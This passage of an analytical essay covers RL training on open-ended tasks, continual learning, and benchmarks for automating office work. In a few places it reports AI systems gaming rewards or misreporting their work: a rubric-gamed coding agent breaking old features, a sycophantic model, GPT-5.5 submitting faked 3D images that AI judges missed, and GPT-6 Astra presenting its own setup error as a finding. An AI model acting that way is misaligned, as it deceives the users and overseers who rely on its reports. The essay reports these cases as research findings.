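| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on maths improved open-ended conversation a great deal, but training on conversation improved it much more, and improved maths and code nearly as much as maths training did. Training on 230,000 checkable questions from many fields did not close the gap in conversation; the resulting model scored 30.3 and 65.0 on the two chat tests. This counts against Douglas's analogy, because the extra variety helped very little with work that has no answer key.

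Other researchers have also found that training on messy tasks can improve performance on clean ones. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a small model trained on knowledge questions got better at maths but worse at knowledge questions. *LegalOne* (2026) reports that RL on legal material alone unexpectedly improved general reasoning. Labs began with maths and code because those were easy to score, but starting with messier tasks might have led to more transfer.

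The chat scores should be read with some caution because another model judged both tests. A habit that graders generally score highly would therefore raise both the reward and the test score. The models trained with the reward model also wrote longer answers. When the team adjusted Arena-Hard for length and formatting, chat training still scored 77.0, compared with 62.8 for maths training, so length explains little of the difference.

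Surge has also trained models directly on rubrics. Mehta and colleagues describe an earlier project that rewarded a model for the fraction of expert-written criteria its answer met. The model trained only on single-turn conversations, but its largest gains were on longer ones, including 22.1 points on a test of whether a model keeps following earlier instructions.

Partial marks help on hard tasks. Under pass-or-fail marking, every attempt in a group may fail, and the model then learns nothing from them. With a rubric, an attempt that meets seven of twelve criteria still scores higher than one that meets three.

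They also create new ways to cheat. A programming agent could satisfy more of the new requirements by breaking features that already worked. Surge's coding reward therefore falls to zero if any existing feature breaks, so an attempt that meets all 12 new requirements but fails one of 100 older tests scores zero. A rubric for office work could similarly give zero to any document with an invented citation.

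People are just as easy to exploit, since a flattering answer may please them and still be wrong. Douglas mentioned the sycophancy of an OpenAI model when explaining why a user's thumbs-up can be "a pretty terrible reward signal".

### The Nobel before the Pulitzer

Douglas thought a model was in some respects more likely to win a Nobel Prize, or at least to help substantially with the work behind one, than to write a Pulitzer-winning novel. He said scientific work has "more layers of verifiability". A researcher can check a calculation, a prediction and an experiment separately, while a novelist gets no such confirmation along the way.

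He knew someone at an AI company who had tried to teach models to write well. This person had trouble finding human writers whose taste he trusted and who wouldn't encourage the model to write slop. The effort worked to some degree, partly because he reduced the number of judges. With a medical rubric, a lab can add more doctors to average out their errors, but averaging more readers' preferences may just produce inoffensive prose.

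Bricken was less pessimistic about writing. He knew of at least two people who had produced whole books with language models, which he credited to their skill at prompting. But they supplied the judgement themselves, so their books don't show that a model could have learned it.

Most office writing only has to be clear and correct. Patel asked whether it was more important for a test to distinguish a great biography from a prize-winning one or to measure progress from mediocre to good. Douglas said that a lab first needs to measure progress at the lower levels. Researchers had relied on one maths test for so long because its five difficulty levels started fairly easy, and the much harder FrontierMath became useful only later. By that reasoning, rubrics could make models good enough for most memos long before anyone works out how to reward taste.

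### Messy work in 2026

Dubois believes this is already happening. According to The Transcript Desk, he said o1 and o3 relied on simplifying assumptions about the world that OpenAI has since been removing, so that it can train its models to be useful to the people who use them. He sees nothing special about maths or coding, and no reason the same method would not work in law, medicine or finance.

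Dubois separated two meanings of "generalize", much as Patel did in his question. An algorithm such as GRPO carries over well from one field to another, but a model trained in one field carries over only where the skills overlap, so each new field needs its own data and people who understand it. Dubois admitted that he wouldn't know what to fix in a model's legal work because he doesn't know the law, whereas the people who build coding models use them every day.

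In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Dubois could also be right, because if models improve at letters and memos but improve faster at proofs and programs, they will become more useful even as the gap grows. Epoch AI's finding that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and maths is consistent with this.

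They disagree more about whether the gap will narrow. It should narrow as labs build graders for more fields if it exists because they started with the easy ones, but more graders will help less if the cause is that nobody can say precisely what makes open-ended work good. Dubois noted that every new evaluation also shows labs how to make training data, so models soon do very well on it and it stops being informative. A rising score on a legal rubric could therefore mean better legal work or just better answers to rubrics, and a lab would need lawyers who had no part in writing the rubric to tell which.

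## Learning on the job

A new lawyer's letters usually improve within a few months, as clients complain, a senior colleague crosses things out and the lawyer notices what works. A language model has the same abilities in its hundredth session as in its first, and Patel thinks this lack of improvement is the main reason models can't yet do office jobs. In his June 2025 essay answering Bricken on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he argued that people are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise.

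### A hundred hours of podcast work

Patel had probably spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models. He wanted them to tidy automatic transcripts, pick clips to post on Twitter and write essays with him a passage at a time. Models should have been good at these tasks, which are short, self-contained and purely language-based, but he rated the results five out of ten.

The score also never rose. He could reword the prompt, but he had no way to give a model the general advice he would give an editor. He compared this to teaching saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes on what went wrong to the next student, who has never played. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. Claude 4 Opus could technically clean up a transcript, but he still paid a person to do it because the person would learn what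 he liked.

He found writing essays with a model more encouraging. Its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, so he wrote his own version and showed it to the model. After that, its suggestions became good. The model had learned something about his style from very few corrections, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

### Notes, sessions and weights

A model can keep a lesson in three places:

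| Place | How it works | How long the lesson lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | The model writes text to a file, and software adds it to later prompts | As long as the file does | Holds only what the model can put into words |
| The session | The model draws on everything in its context window | Until the session ends | Uses a lot of memory |
| The weights | Training changes the model itself | Until later training overwrites it | Needs many examples |

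Coding agents already combine long sessions with notes. When a session grows too long, Claude Code replaces it with a summary. Patel found that the agent would often then undo an improvement they had worked hard on together, because the summary had left out the reason for it. He expected summaries to work less well outside programming, where less of the important information is written down.

Long enough sessions would make the summaries unnecessary. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel reports the optimists' argument that if employees need six months to become productive, a lab could make the context window large enough to hold six months of work. He objects that this would take too much memory. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, each token in a session takes up 320 kilobytes, so a million tokens, or about an hour of video, would need 320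 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights. By contrast, training compressed 15 trillion tokens into those weights, at about 0.075 bits per token.

Newer designs store sessions more compactly, and Patel doesn't think network design is the main obstacle. He also sees a benefit in compression, because people get better at their jobs by keeping a few useful insights rather than remembering every detail of each day.

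### Feedback and demonstrations

Bricken told Patel that people need more teaching than they remember. Someone who has never used Photoshop and has to edit a photo, he said, will probably look for a video of somebody else doing it. Patel answered that labs surely give models at least that much instruction for every task. Bricken was right that people don't learn from nothing, but his example also shows how little teaching they need, since most people can start working after one video and improve by themselves.

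Earlier in the conversation, Patel had asked whether labs would have to build practice material for every skill, which might take a decade. Douglas said detailed teaching would be best but costs a lot. Universities can pay doctoral students to grade maths students only because they select so few of them. Patel thought such teaching should make more economic sense for a model, since every copy benefits from what a lab teaches once. Douglas partly agreed but said labs were still spending far more on computing power than on people. Otherwise, he said, Scale AI, which supplies human-made training data, would have revenue of around $10 billion.

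Patel's economic argument works for skills that many customers need. A lab can spread the cost of teaching a model Excel over millions of users, but only one firm benefits when the model learns that a particular client charges family holidays to the company card.

### How much context users provide

Bricken also suspected that users give models too little to work with. Douglas agreed with Patel that people spend weeks giving feedback to a new employee but give up on a model within minutes. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called Patel's trouble with essays a "Skill Issue" and wrote that Patel's efforts were nothing compared with the work somebody could put into such tools.

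Patel's own experience partly supports the researchers. If a few rewritten paragraphs teach a model his style, he could save them and paste them in at the start of every session. This would teach the model any preference he can demonstrate. But his editors also learned for themselves what appealed to the audience, and nobody could have put those lessons in a prompt beforehand.

### Brain size and learning from few examples

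Another of Bricken's explanations was that models are still too small. Larger models learn from fewer examples, and he thought today's were probably still smaller than a human brain. He put the brain at 30 to 300 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, which is 15 to 150 times the roughly 2 trillion parameters of a large Llama model. He admitted he didn't know how to convert synapses into parameters.

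Research on how models work internally gives this idea some support. Douglas described a finding that small models use separate neurons for different languages, while larger ones share more concepts between languages. This is surprising, because a larger model has more room to keep languages separate. Sharing should help a model learn from fewer examples, since what it learns about an idea in English can also apply in French.

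However, size can't be the whole explanation, because models pick up new things quickly within a session but slowly during training, with the same number of parameters. In his 2026 essay, Patel estimates that models in training learn from examples about a millionth as efficiently as a person does. Larger models also need more compute for every RL attempt. Douglas said a model with 100 trillion parameters would be too slow for its better learning to be worthwhile.

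Douglas conceded Patel's main point. "Currently, we do not have evidence that they're as sample efficient as humans," he said of models. Sample efficiency is how much a learner gets out of each example. He still thought a lab could teach a model anything for which it had a clean enough signal. He believed the effect on the world would be enormous even if models learned a thousand times less efficiently than people, because many copies could learn at once.

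How much the copies help depends on the lesson. Suppose a model needs k times as many examples as a person, and N copies pool what they learn. Then:

learning time, compared with a person's = k / N

If k is 1,000 and 10,000 copies do bookkeeping, together they learn a general bookkeeping skill in a tenth of the time a person would need. But only one copy works for the client with the holiday charges, so learning that client's habits takes 1,000 times as long as a person would need. If k is a million, as Patel suggests, even the general skill takes 100 times as long as it would take a person.

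### A feedback loop for one podcast

Douglas thought models would become incredible at Patel's work if somebody created "the Dwarkesh Podcast RL feedback loop". No such loop existed. A user could tell a model "not like that", but the model wouldn't be trained on the correction. In a reply to the June 2025 essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that simple fine-tuning with a little RL would probably solve Patel's podcast problems. He thought companies just hadn't made this easy to do.

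A system that learns on the job would be hard to build well, partly because users' behaviour is easy to misread. Douglas said that when Claude's code is 90% right, he sometimes closes the suggestion and copies out what he wanted. A system that counted this as a rejection would learn the wrong lesson. One user also produces very little data. A weekly podcast has 52 episodes a year, whereas R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million scored attempts. Each episode contains many passages to correct, but not nearly enough to close that gap.

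Greenblatt doesn't see a fundamental difference between RL and the way people learn at work. He suggests that people notice when something has gone well or badly and adjust, much as in RL. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each experience, but he considers these differences of degree and says models are improving at both.

He nevertheless expects fully automated AI research to come before models match the best people at learning on the job. He estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime and that training runs would soon use 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. If models could learn as much from each example as people do, with the same amount of computation, the labs would already have enough computing power to build something vastly superhuman.

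Douglas expected learning on the job to begin "over the next year or two", that is, by May 2027, and thought the difficulties were more social than technical. Patel disagreed, saying that nobody at his podcast had vetoed the idea and that the models lacked the ability. Dubois's 2026 account supports Patel. Dubois told Turck that permissions and privacy are major hurdles inside companies, since a model must not reveal to one employee what it learned from another. But according to The Transcript Desk's transcript, he also said OpenAI hadn't solved the problem "even for a single user", where those hurdles hardly apply.

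### Patel's dilemma

In the December 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel argued that training models on simulated browsers and spreadsheets is pointless if they will soon be able to learn on the job. If they won't, he argued, the training is a sign that AGI isn't close. He quoted Beren Millidge, who compared labs that spend billions of dollars on examples from experts to the programmers of the expert systems era, who wrote experts' knowledge into software by hand.

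One answer is that teaching a model a skill once costs less than having every copy learn it at work. Patel accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but thought people underestimated how much of a job is specific to one company. He described a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this reply missed what makes people valuable, because nobody would build a separate training process for each small task, such as handling the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides.

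A commenter on the essay offered a stronger answer, similar to Douglas's analogy with GPT-4. If practice in enough different environments taught a model to handle new situations, practicing Excel would be useful even for a model that was about to start learning on the job.

By June 2026, Patel had come close to this view himself. He wrote that RL produces an agent competent enough to send out into the world to gain experience, and that a later method would teach it to learn from that experience. If he is right, the labs' need to train models on office software doesn't show that humanlike learning is far away.

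He still had doubts about work that a lab can't repeat. A thousand agents can attempt the same programming task from the same starting point, but nobody can rerun an election or the founding of a company a thousand times. Patel thinks a similar problem slowed progress on computer use, because Amazon would block a thousand agents practising its checkout. Engineers can get around this by building a copy of a shop's website, but they have no way to reproduce Texas politics. In such fields, a model has to learn from a few examples or rely on what it learned elsewhere.

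### Could automated researchers solve it?

Another way to resolve the dilemma is to use RL to automate AI research and have the automated researchers work out how models can learn on the job. Patel objected that a lab with this plan wouldn't need to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides. Teaching them to do so is weak evidence about the labs' beliefs, because they also need paying customers. His main objection was that a system without a child's ability to learn couldn't discover how that ability works. The commenter replied that the system only has to speed up ordinary research. If continual learning were 5 to 15 years away at the current pace, fast enough agents could cut that to one to three years.

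Douglas's case for automating research rests on its clear reward, since a researcher can check whether the loss went down. Recent results suggest that models are good at the parts of research with such a reward. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the human experts' scores with less than half the experimental computing power, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The baseline was demanding, as it used the best attempt from at least two experts on each problem, but the size of the model's advantage in computing power is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37 times.

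This undermines Patel's main objection. A model that can't learn on the job can still design good experiments, which might help people find out how to make it learn. But Sherburn chose the problems in advance. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, a study in political economy rather than AI, Hall and Myers (2026) tested whether models could also choose good questions. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but they mostly failed to come up with better questions.

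Figures from inside OpenAI are similarly uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without help, 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs models for users. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had met its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI also warned that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much as its measures of coding and experiments.

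*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in its November assessment of Anthropic, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that AI's work on research probably caused most of the acceleration.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, made a similar claim about his company in late November. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities and said it had contributed to faster launches.

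The article uses "recursive self-improvement" for any help that AI gives scientists in designing, training or debugging its successors. More frequent launches don't necessarily mean faster progress, since each new model may be a smaller step. Kavukcuoglu's remark is also weaker evidence than METR's assessment, because he was describing his own company's success, while METR is an outside evaluator that estimated the size of the effect.

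In December 2025 Patel thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. If research on it went twice as fast, that would become two and a half to five years, well short of the commenter's fivefold compression. Research on continual learning may also speed up less than other research, because the loss is a poor measure of progress on it. To find out whether a model is more useful to a firm after six months, a lab has to wait six months. It can run a quicker test, such as how well a model remembers corrections in a simulated office, but somebody has to judge whether that test measures the right thing.

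*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models AI progress and shows how much the forecast depends on that judgement. It distinguishes between predicting whether a small experiment will work at full scale, which gives quick feedback, and choosing measures that reflect real value, which doesn't. If AI gets better at both equally fast, the model predicts that AI will outperform top experts in June 2027. If it improves a sixth as fast at choosing measures, the date moves back 20 months, to February 2029. Only that assumption differs between the two forecasts, though both rely on one person's assumptions.

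### Continual learning in 2026

Dubois said in 2026 that OpenAI hadn't "quite cracked" continual learning. He suggested plotting a worker's usefulness against time. A model may be more useful than most new employees on its first day, but its line then stays nearly flat while a person's rises. If a model is always worth 60 points a month, and a new employee starts at 20 and steadily gains 10 points a month, the employee overtakes the model after four months and has contributed as much in total after eight. Before joining OpenAI, Dubois had considered founding a company to work on continual learning, but he and his friends assumed OpenAI would solve it quickly. Three years later, he told Turck he didn't know why it was taking so long, though he believed enough resources would solve it.

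Some products already learn from use, but only narrowly. Cursor Tab suggests code edits and trains on which ones programmers accept. Patel points out that it gets over 400 million requests a day and learns the same thing from all of them. He hadn't seen a model change its weights to learn different things for different users.

A method called on-policy self-distillation might need far less data. Zhao, Xie and colleagues, in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, compare it to a student who reviews the solutions and corrects earlier mistakes. It uses two copies of the same model:

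1. One copy, the student, attempts a task.
2. The other copy, the teacher, reads the attempt along with extra information, such as the correct solution or the record of a long session.
3. At each token, the training procedure compares the probabilities that the two copies give to the possible next tokens.
4. It adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

With q for the task, c for the extra information and y for what the student has written so far, training reduces the average of this difference:

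D( student(next token | q, y), teacher(next token | q, c, y) )

Suppose the student labels a client's holiday charge a business expense. The teacher is given the client's explanation, so it assigns a high probability to "personal, to be repaid". Training moves the student towards that answer, and it should eventually label the charge correctly without the explanation. The method needs no answer key, and it corrects the student at every token, whereas RL with a pass-or-fail check gives one score for the whole attempt. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this kind of training to having a chess teacher grade each of your own moves.

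In his talk *Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation*, the machine-learning researcher Jonas Hübotter (2026) presents self-distillation as a way to learn continually from arbitrary data. In his slides, he mentions a coding agent, similar to Claude Code, that updates its own weights. In a later version of the talk, he argues that a programmer learns from error messages and speed measurements, while ordinary RL reduces all of this to a 0 or a 1.

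The method can also damage a model's reasoning. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that reasoning models trained this way checked their work, backtracked and expressed doubt less often, even after allowing for the length of their answers. This is probably because the teacher is given the solution and so has little to check. In *What are the problems with self-distillation?*, rosikand (2026) cites further experiments in which the method made reasoning worse in some subjects. Also, if the teacher draws the wrong lesson from the session, training will make the mistake permanent.

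Patel also describes a more speculative method, which he calls dreaming, where a model builds a simulation of its workplace and practises there. The game-playing program EfficientZero would probably beat a novice after both had spent two hours on an unfamiliar Atari game, but it plays dozens of imagined games for each step of the real one. An office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

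He imagines that by the end of 2027 a model might work alongside someone for a week and get a thumbs up or down at the end. After a thumbs up, the lab would use distillation, dreaming or some other method to add what the model had learned to its weights. The rating would contain at most one bit of information, so the model would have to learn nearly everything from the record of the week. The rating would also determine which weeks the model learned from, and a user who prefers flattery to correction would approve the wrong ones.

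## Automating white-collar work one task at a time

Douglas and Bricken thought labs could automate office work even if none of these methods for learning on the job ever succeeded. Near the end of the May 2025 interview, Bricken said people should expect this automation within five years even if AI progress "totally stalls", because the work is so valuable and the data so easy to collect. Douglas agreed, telling Patel that automation was "so trivially worthwhile" given its cost compared with total office salaries.

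Bricken spoke of AI progress stopping, which taken literally would freeze the models of May 2025. Douglas spoke only of algorithmic progress stopping, so labs would keep the same training methods but could still collect data and train better models. Bricken probably meant much the same, since he talked about feeding the model every task by hand, which would help only if labs kept training it.

Patel replied to both versions in June 2025 on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He wrote that if progress stopped that day, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away. He added that more data would leave things "substantially similar" as long as models couldn't learn on the job. The disagreement is therefore about how much of a job a lab can automate by collecting more data.

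### From screen recordings to rewards

In its fullest form, the method Douglas described to Patel would work like this:

1. Employers record what their staff do on screen, including the files they open and the messages they answer.
2. The lab trains a model to predict these recordings, as pre-training does with text, so that it can produce plausible stretches of office work.
3. The model attempts whole assignments many times.
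4. A check on the result, such as whether a website works, supplies the reward.

The recordings would supply the early successes that RL needs. Douglas also said robots lag behind coding agents because nobody has a record of human movement comparable to GitHub, a huge public store of code.

A recording leaves out most of the thinking, however. Suppose an insurance clerk reads a letter, thinks for a minute and rejects the claim. The recording includes the letter and the rejection but not the reason, which the model most needs to learn. RL could make up for the missing reasoning if a check showed whether the rejection was right, but the firm may not find out until the customer appeals months later.

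Brendan Foody, whose company Mercor hires experts to help train models, also thinks ways of marking work are more valuable than examples of finished work. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, recorded in October 2025, he said that a rubric or a unit test lets a model try the same problem many times and learn from the scores. Mercor had advertised for poets at $150 an hour, a rate Foody could justify because a lab that teaches a model something once can use it for billions of people. He sells this kind of data, so he has a reason to rate it highly.

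### What the training would cost

Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people at $80,000 a year, for total annual wages of $8 billion. If a lab could spend $100 million to train a model to do the work, the training would cost 1.25% of one year's wages. Douglas seems to have had this situation in mind, and the conclusion would hold even if he were wrong about the cost by a factor of ten.

Now suppose that employers do the work so differently that it splits into 10,000 variants, and that each needs $100,000 of training. The total is $1 billion, or 12.5% of a year's wages. That is still a good investment on paper, but each variant now covers only ten people. In general:

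cost as a share of a year's wages = c / (n · w)

Here c is the cost of one training effort, n is the number of people whose work it covers, and w is the yearly wage.

| People covered | Cost of training | Their yearly wages | Cost as a share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100 million | $8 billion | 1.25% |
| 10 | $100,000 | $800,000 | 12.5% |
| 1 | $100,000 | $80,000 | 125% |
| 10 | $7.5 million | $800,000 | About 940% |

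The last row uses market prices. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, report that a practice task usually costs between $200 and $2,000 to make. They also cite an estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu's company, Mechanize, that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing power for each task during RL. At the top of the range, the two costs add up to $4,400 per task, so $100,000 pays for about 23 tasks. The 1,700 tasks in Surge AI's programming experiment, described earlier, would cost about $7.5 million at that price.

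The result therefore depends mostly on how many people one training effort can cover and how many practice tasks it takes, and less on the size of the wage bill, which Douglas stressed. A model that already knows bookkeeping might need only 23 examples to learn a firm's way of doing it, but current RL methods usually need far more.

Work also changes, so a firm that replaces its software every two years has to pay for the training again each time. In his December 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel said that the tasks requiring judgement differ from day to day even for the same person. If so, training on yesterday's tasks would help only where it taught the model something about tomorrow's, and the lab would be relying on the general ability that this fallback was supposed to make unnecessary.

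If competition pushed prices down, as McGrew expected, a lab would also collect less than the whole wage. At a tenth of the wages, it would earn back $100 million in about six weeks in the first case. With 10,000 variants, it would need 15 months to earn back its $1 billion, not counting the cost of the computing power to run the model.

That running cost looks manageable for plain text. A wage of $80,000 a year is about $40 an hour, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the same price for a million output tokens. Few clerks write close to a million tokens an hour, but an agent that reasons at length and repeatedly rereads large files will use many more tokens than appear in its final answer.

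Douglas's case is strong for large occupations with standard procedures, such as payroll, but much weaker for jobs that depend on knowing how one company works, when only ten or so people have that knowledge.

### Could it take a decade?

Patel worried about "a decade of grinding through these sub-skills", and Douglas answered that a lab can replace some of the teaching with computing power. How long the rest of the teaching takes depends on how much of it people can do at the same time. If each task took one person-month, 1,000 people could prepare 10,000 tasks in ten months, while 100 people would need more than eight years. A decade is a reasonable guess for a small team, but a lab with enough money could hire a larger one.

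However, one founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was fairly easy but managing them and checking their work was hard. Another interviewee worried about contractors who let language models do their work. A lab that multiplied its staff by ten might get ten times as many tasks, many of them useless for training.

### How a quarter could be right

Patel didn't say how he arrived at his figure of under 25%. A simple calculation shows how it could be right even if models did most of the tasks in a job:

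share of hours saved = a · (1 − v)

Here a is the share of working hours spent on tasks that the model can usefully attempt. People still have to explain those tasks and check and correct the results, and v is the time this takes as a fraction of the time they would need to do the tasks themselves.

| Share of hours the model can attempt | Time spent explaining, checking and repairing | Hours saved |
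|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 72% |
| 80% | 40% | 48% |
| 80% | 70% | 24% |

Patel and Douglas could agree that models will attempt 80% of office work and still differ by a factor of three in their estimates of the hours saved. More data should lower v when a model makes the same mistake at every firm, but it will help less when the mistake comes from not knowing what a particular employer wants, which Patel considers the usual problem. The hours saved are also only a rough guide to jobs lost, because cheaper work may attract more customers.

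Greenblatt, who had defended RL against Patel's account of how people learn, also doubted that mass automation would happen without further progress, but he put less of the blame on models' trouble learning on the job. In his reply, posted under the essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he said that other weaknesses limited models on most useful tasks. At programming, for example, they couldn't match a person who had three hours, typically because they were bad agents or got confused. If he was right, Patel was too pessimistic about what extra training could do, since RL can reduce that kind of confusion.

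In the fuller version of his December essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel added that the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work. Comparing models with the median employee therefore overstates how much value they can create. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of economic growth, but a weaker reason to think jobs are safe, because a model that matched the median employee could threaten many jobs without matching the best people in any field.

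Patel also wrote that labs can't automate "even a single job" by building in a fixed set of skills. That fits with his earlier estimate only if employers cut staff by giving the remaining work to fewer people. Slow adoption by firms could also delay automation, but Patel thinks people use this explanation to excuse the models' lack of ability.

### The market for practice tasks

When Patel wrote his December essay, labs were already buying training environments for office work on a large scale. Barber and Denain describe copies of Excel, Airbnb and the Bloomberg terminal in which models practise building pivot tables, finding cheap flats and looking up company figures. A basic copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, and at $2,000 each, the tasks soon cost more than the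 copy itself.

Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter, and labs pay four or five times as much for exclusive access. Barber and Denain cite a report in The Information that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments in the year from September 2025. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, or 1,000 for each of 500 occupations, if none of it were spent on copies of software.

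Most early demand was for maths and coding tasks. Routine office work, such as expense reports, customer records and slides, has become a major area of growth, and one founder expected it to "explode" in 2026. Labs still spent more on computing power than on people, as Douglas had remarked. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026 was around $19 billion.

Tasks also stop being useful for training as a model improves. Interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task when the success rate reached about 70%. A lab therefore has to keep buying harder tasks, or its model will stop improving, possibly well before the model's work is good enough for an employer.

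This spending shows that labs consider office tasks worth training on, as Douglas predicted, but not whether they expect to automate jobs one at a time or hope that training on varied tasks will make their models general. One interviewee said that good tasks should share common skills, which suggests that at least some buyers want what a model learns on one task to help with others.

### Projects a client would accept

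*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best public measure of AI performance on whole pieces of paid work. It contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis. Each comes with the client's instructions, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours.

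Three people examine each result and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. It has risen very quickly:

| Results published | AI agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| October 2025 | Manus (the best at the time) | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
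| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The mid-2026 figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figures come from Anthropic, which ran Fable 5.2 at high effort.

In October 2025 the agents often failed in basic ways. About 36% of their submissions were incomplete, and 18% contained corrupted or empty files. One video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The projects they completed successfully also paid less than average. Manus passed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money ($1,720 of $143,991).

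Better models were only one reason for the improvement by mid-2026. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, the testers added a second agent that acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the instructions and sent the work back until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, compared with $50 for the other models. Half the projects had cost $200 or less when a person did them, so an agent that spent its whole budget would have saved the client little on many of them.

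The same report shows a problem with training on work like this. When the testers replaced the human judges with AI ones, the AI judges overstated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold. In one 3D project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D file and inspecting its geometry. Mazeika and colleagues had already found that detailed marking criteria often weren't enough, because design work could meet them and still look unprofessional.

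Human judges are accurate but expensive. Each took 11.4 minutes on average, so three judges need about 34 minutes in total for each submission. Scoring about 5.3 million attempts, as many as R1-Zero had, would take them three million hours. At $50 an hour, that would cost $150 million, more than the entire training budget in the first example above. A lab could manage with fewer attempts or one judge, but task-by-task training is cheap only where a machine can do most of the scoring.

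The index also leaves out the work central to Patel's argument. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to a client or working in a team, and made sure the instructions and files contained everything necessary, so a freelancer who had never heard of the client could do the work. A score of 41.3% shows that agents can now complete a large share of well-described commissions, but it is weak evidence of whether they could replace an employee who has to find out what the boss wants.

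### Shorter tasks from more occupations

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, tests models on ordinary office work. Professionals in 44 occupations contributed tasks based on their own jobs, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a person's without knowing which was which. The best model at the release, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the person in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2 that December.

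The best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5% that same autumn. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the gap to their projects requiring an agent to produce everything the client ordered, while GDPval uses kinds of task that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. A high GDPval score suggests that a model can help with many jobs, but it doesn't show that the model can complete one on its own.

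OpenAI picked GDPval's occupations from the industries that contribute most to US GDP. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls this a mistake, because AI has its largest effects in a few fields and many tasks aren't worth the price of a model like Fable 5.2. The paper's own test leaves out government and real estate and concentrates on areas such as chip design and finance. That makes sense for following the best models, but Douglas's claim covers white-collar work in general, so GDPval's broader selection is more useful for assessing it. If Kan and colleagues are right about prices, some office tasks will stay with people at least until cheaper models can do them.

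Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

One of the mistakes shows why checking can take so long. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave other models too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A busy reader could easily have believed it, and would have had to go through the set-up to catch the mistake.

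Hong and colleagues had to drop a basic chart-making task from the same test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. So far this looks like the outcome Patel described, in which models take over one part of a job and people keep the rest. The newer models in the November follow-up also fell short of the employee standard.

### Jobs and payrolls

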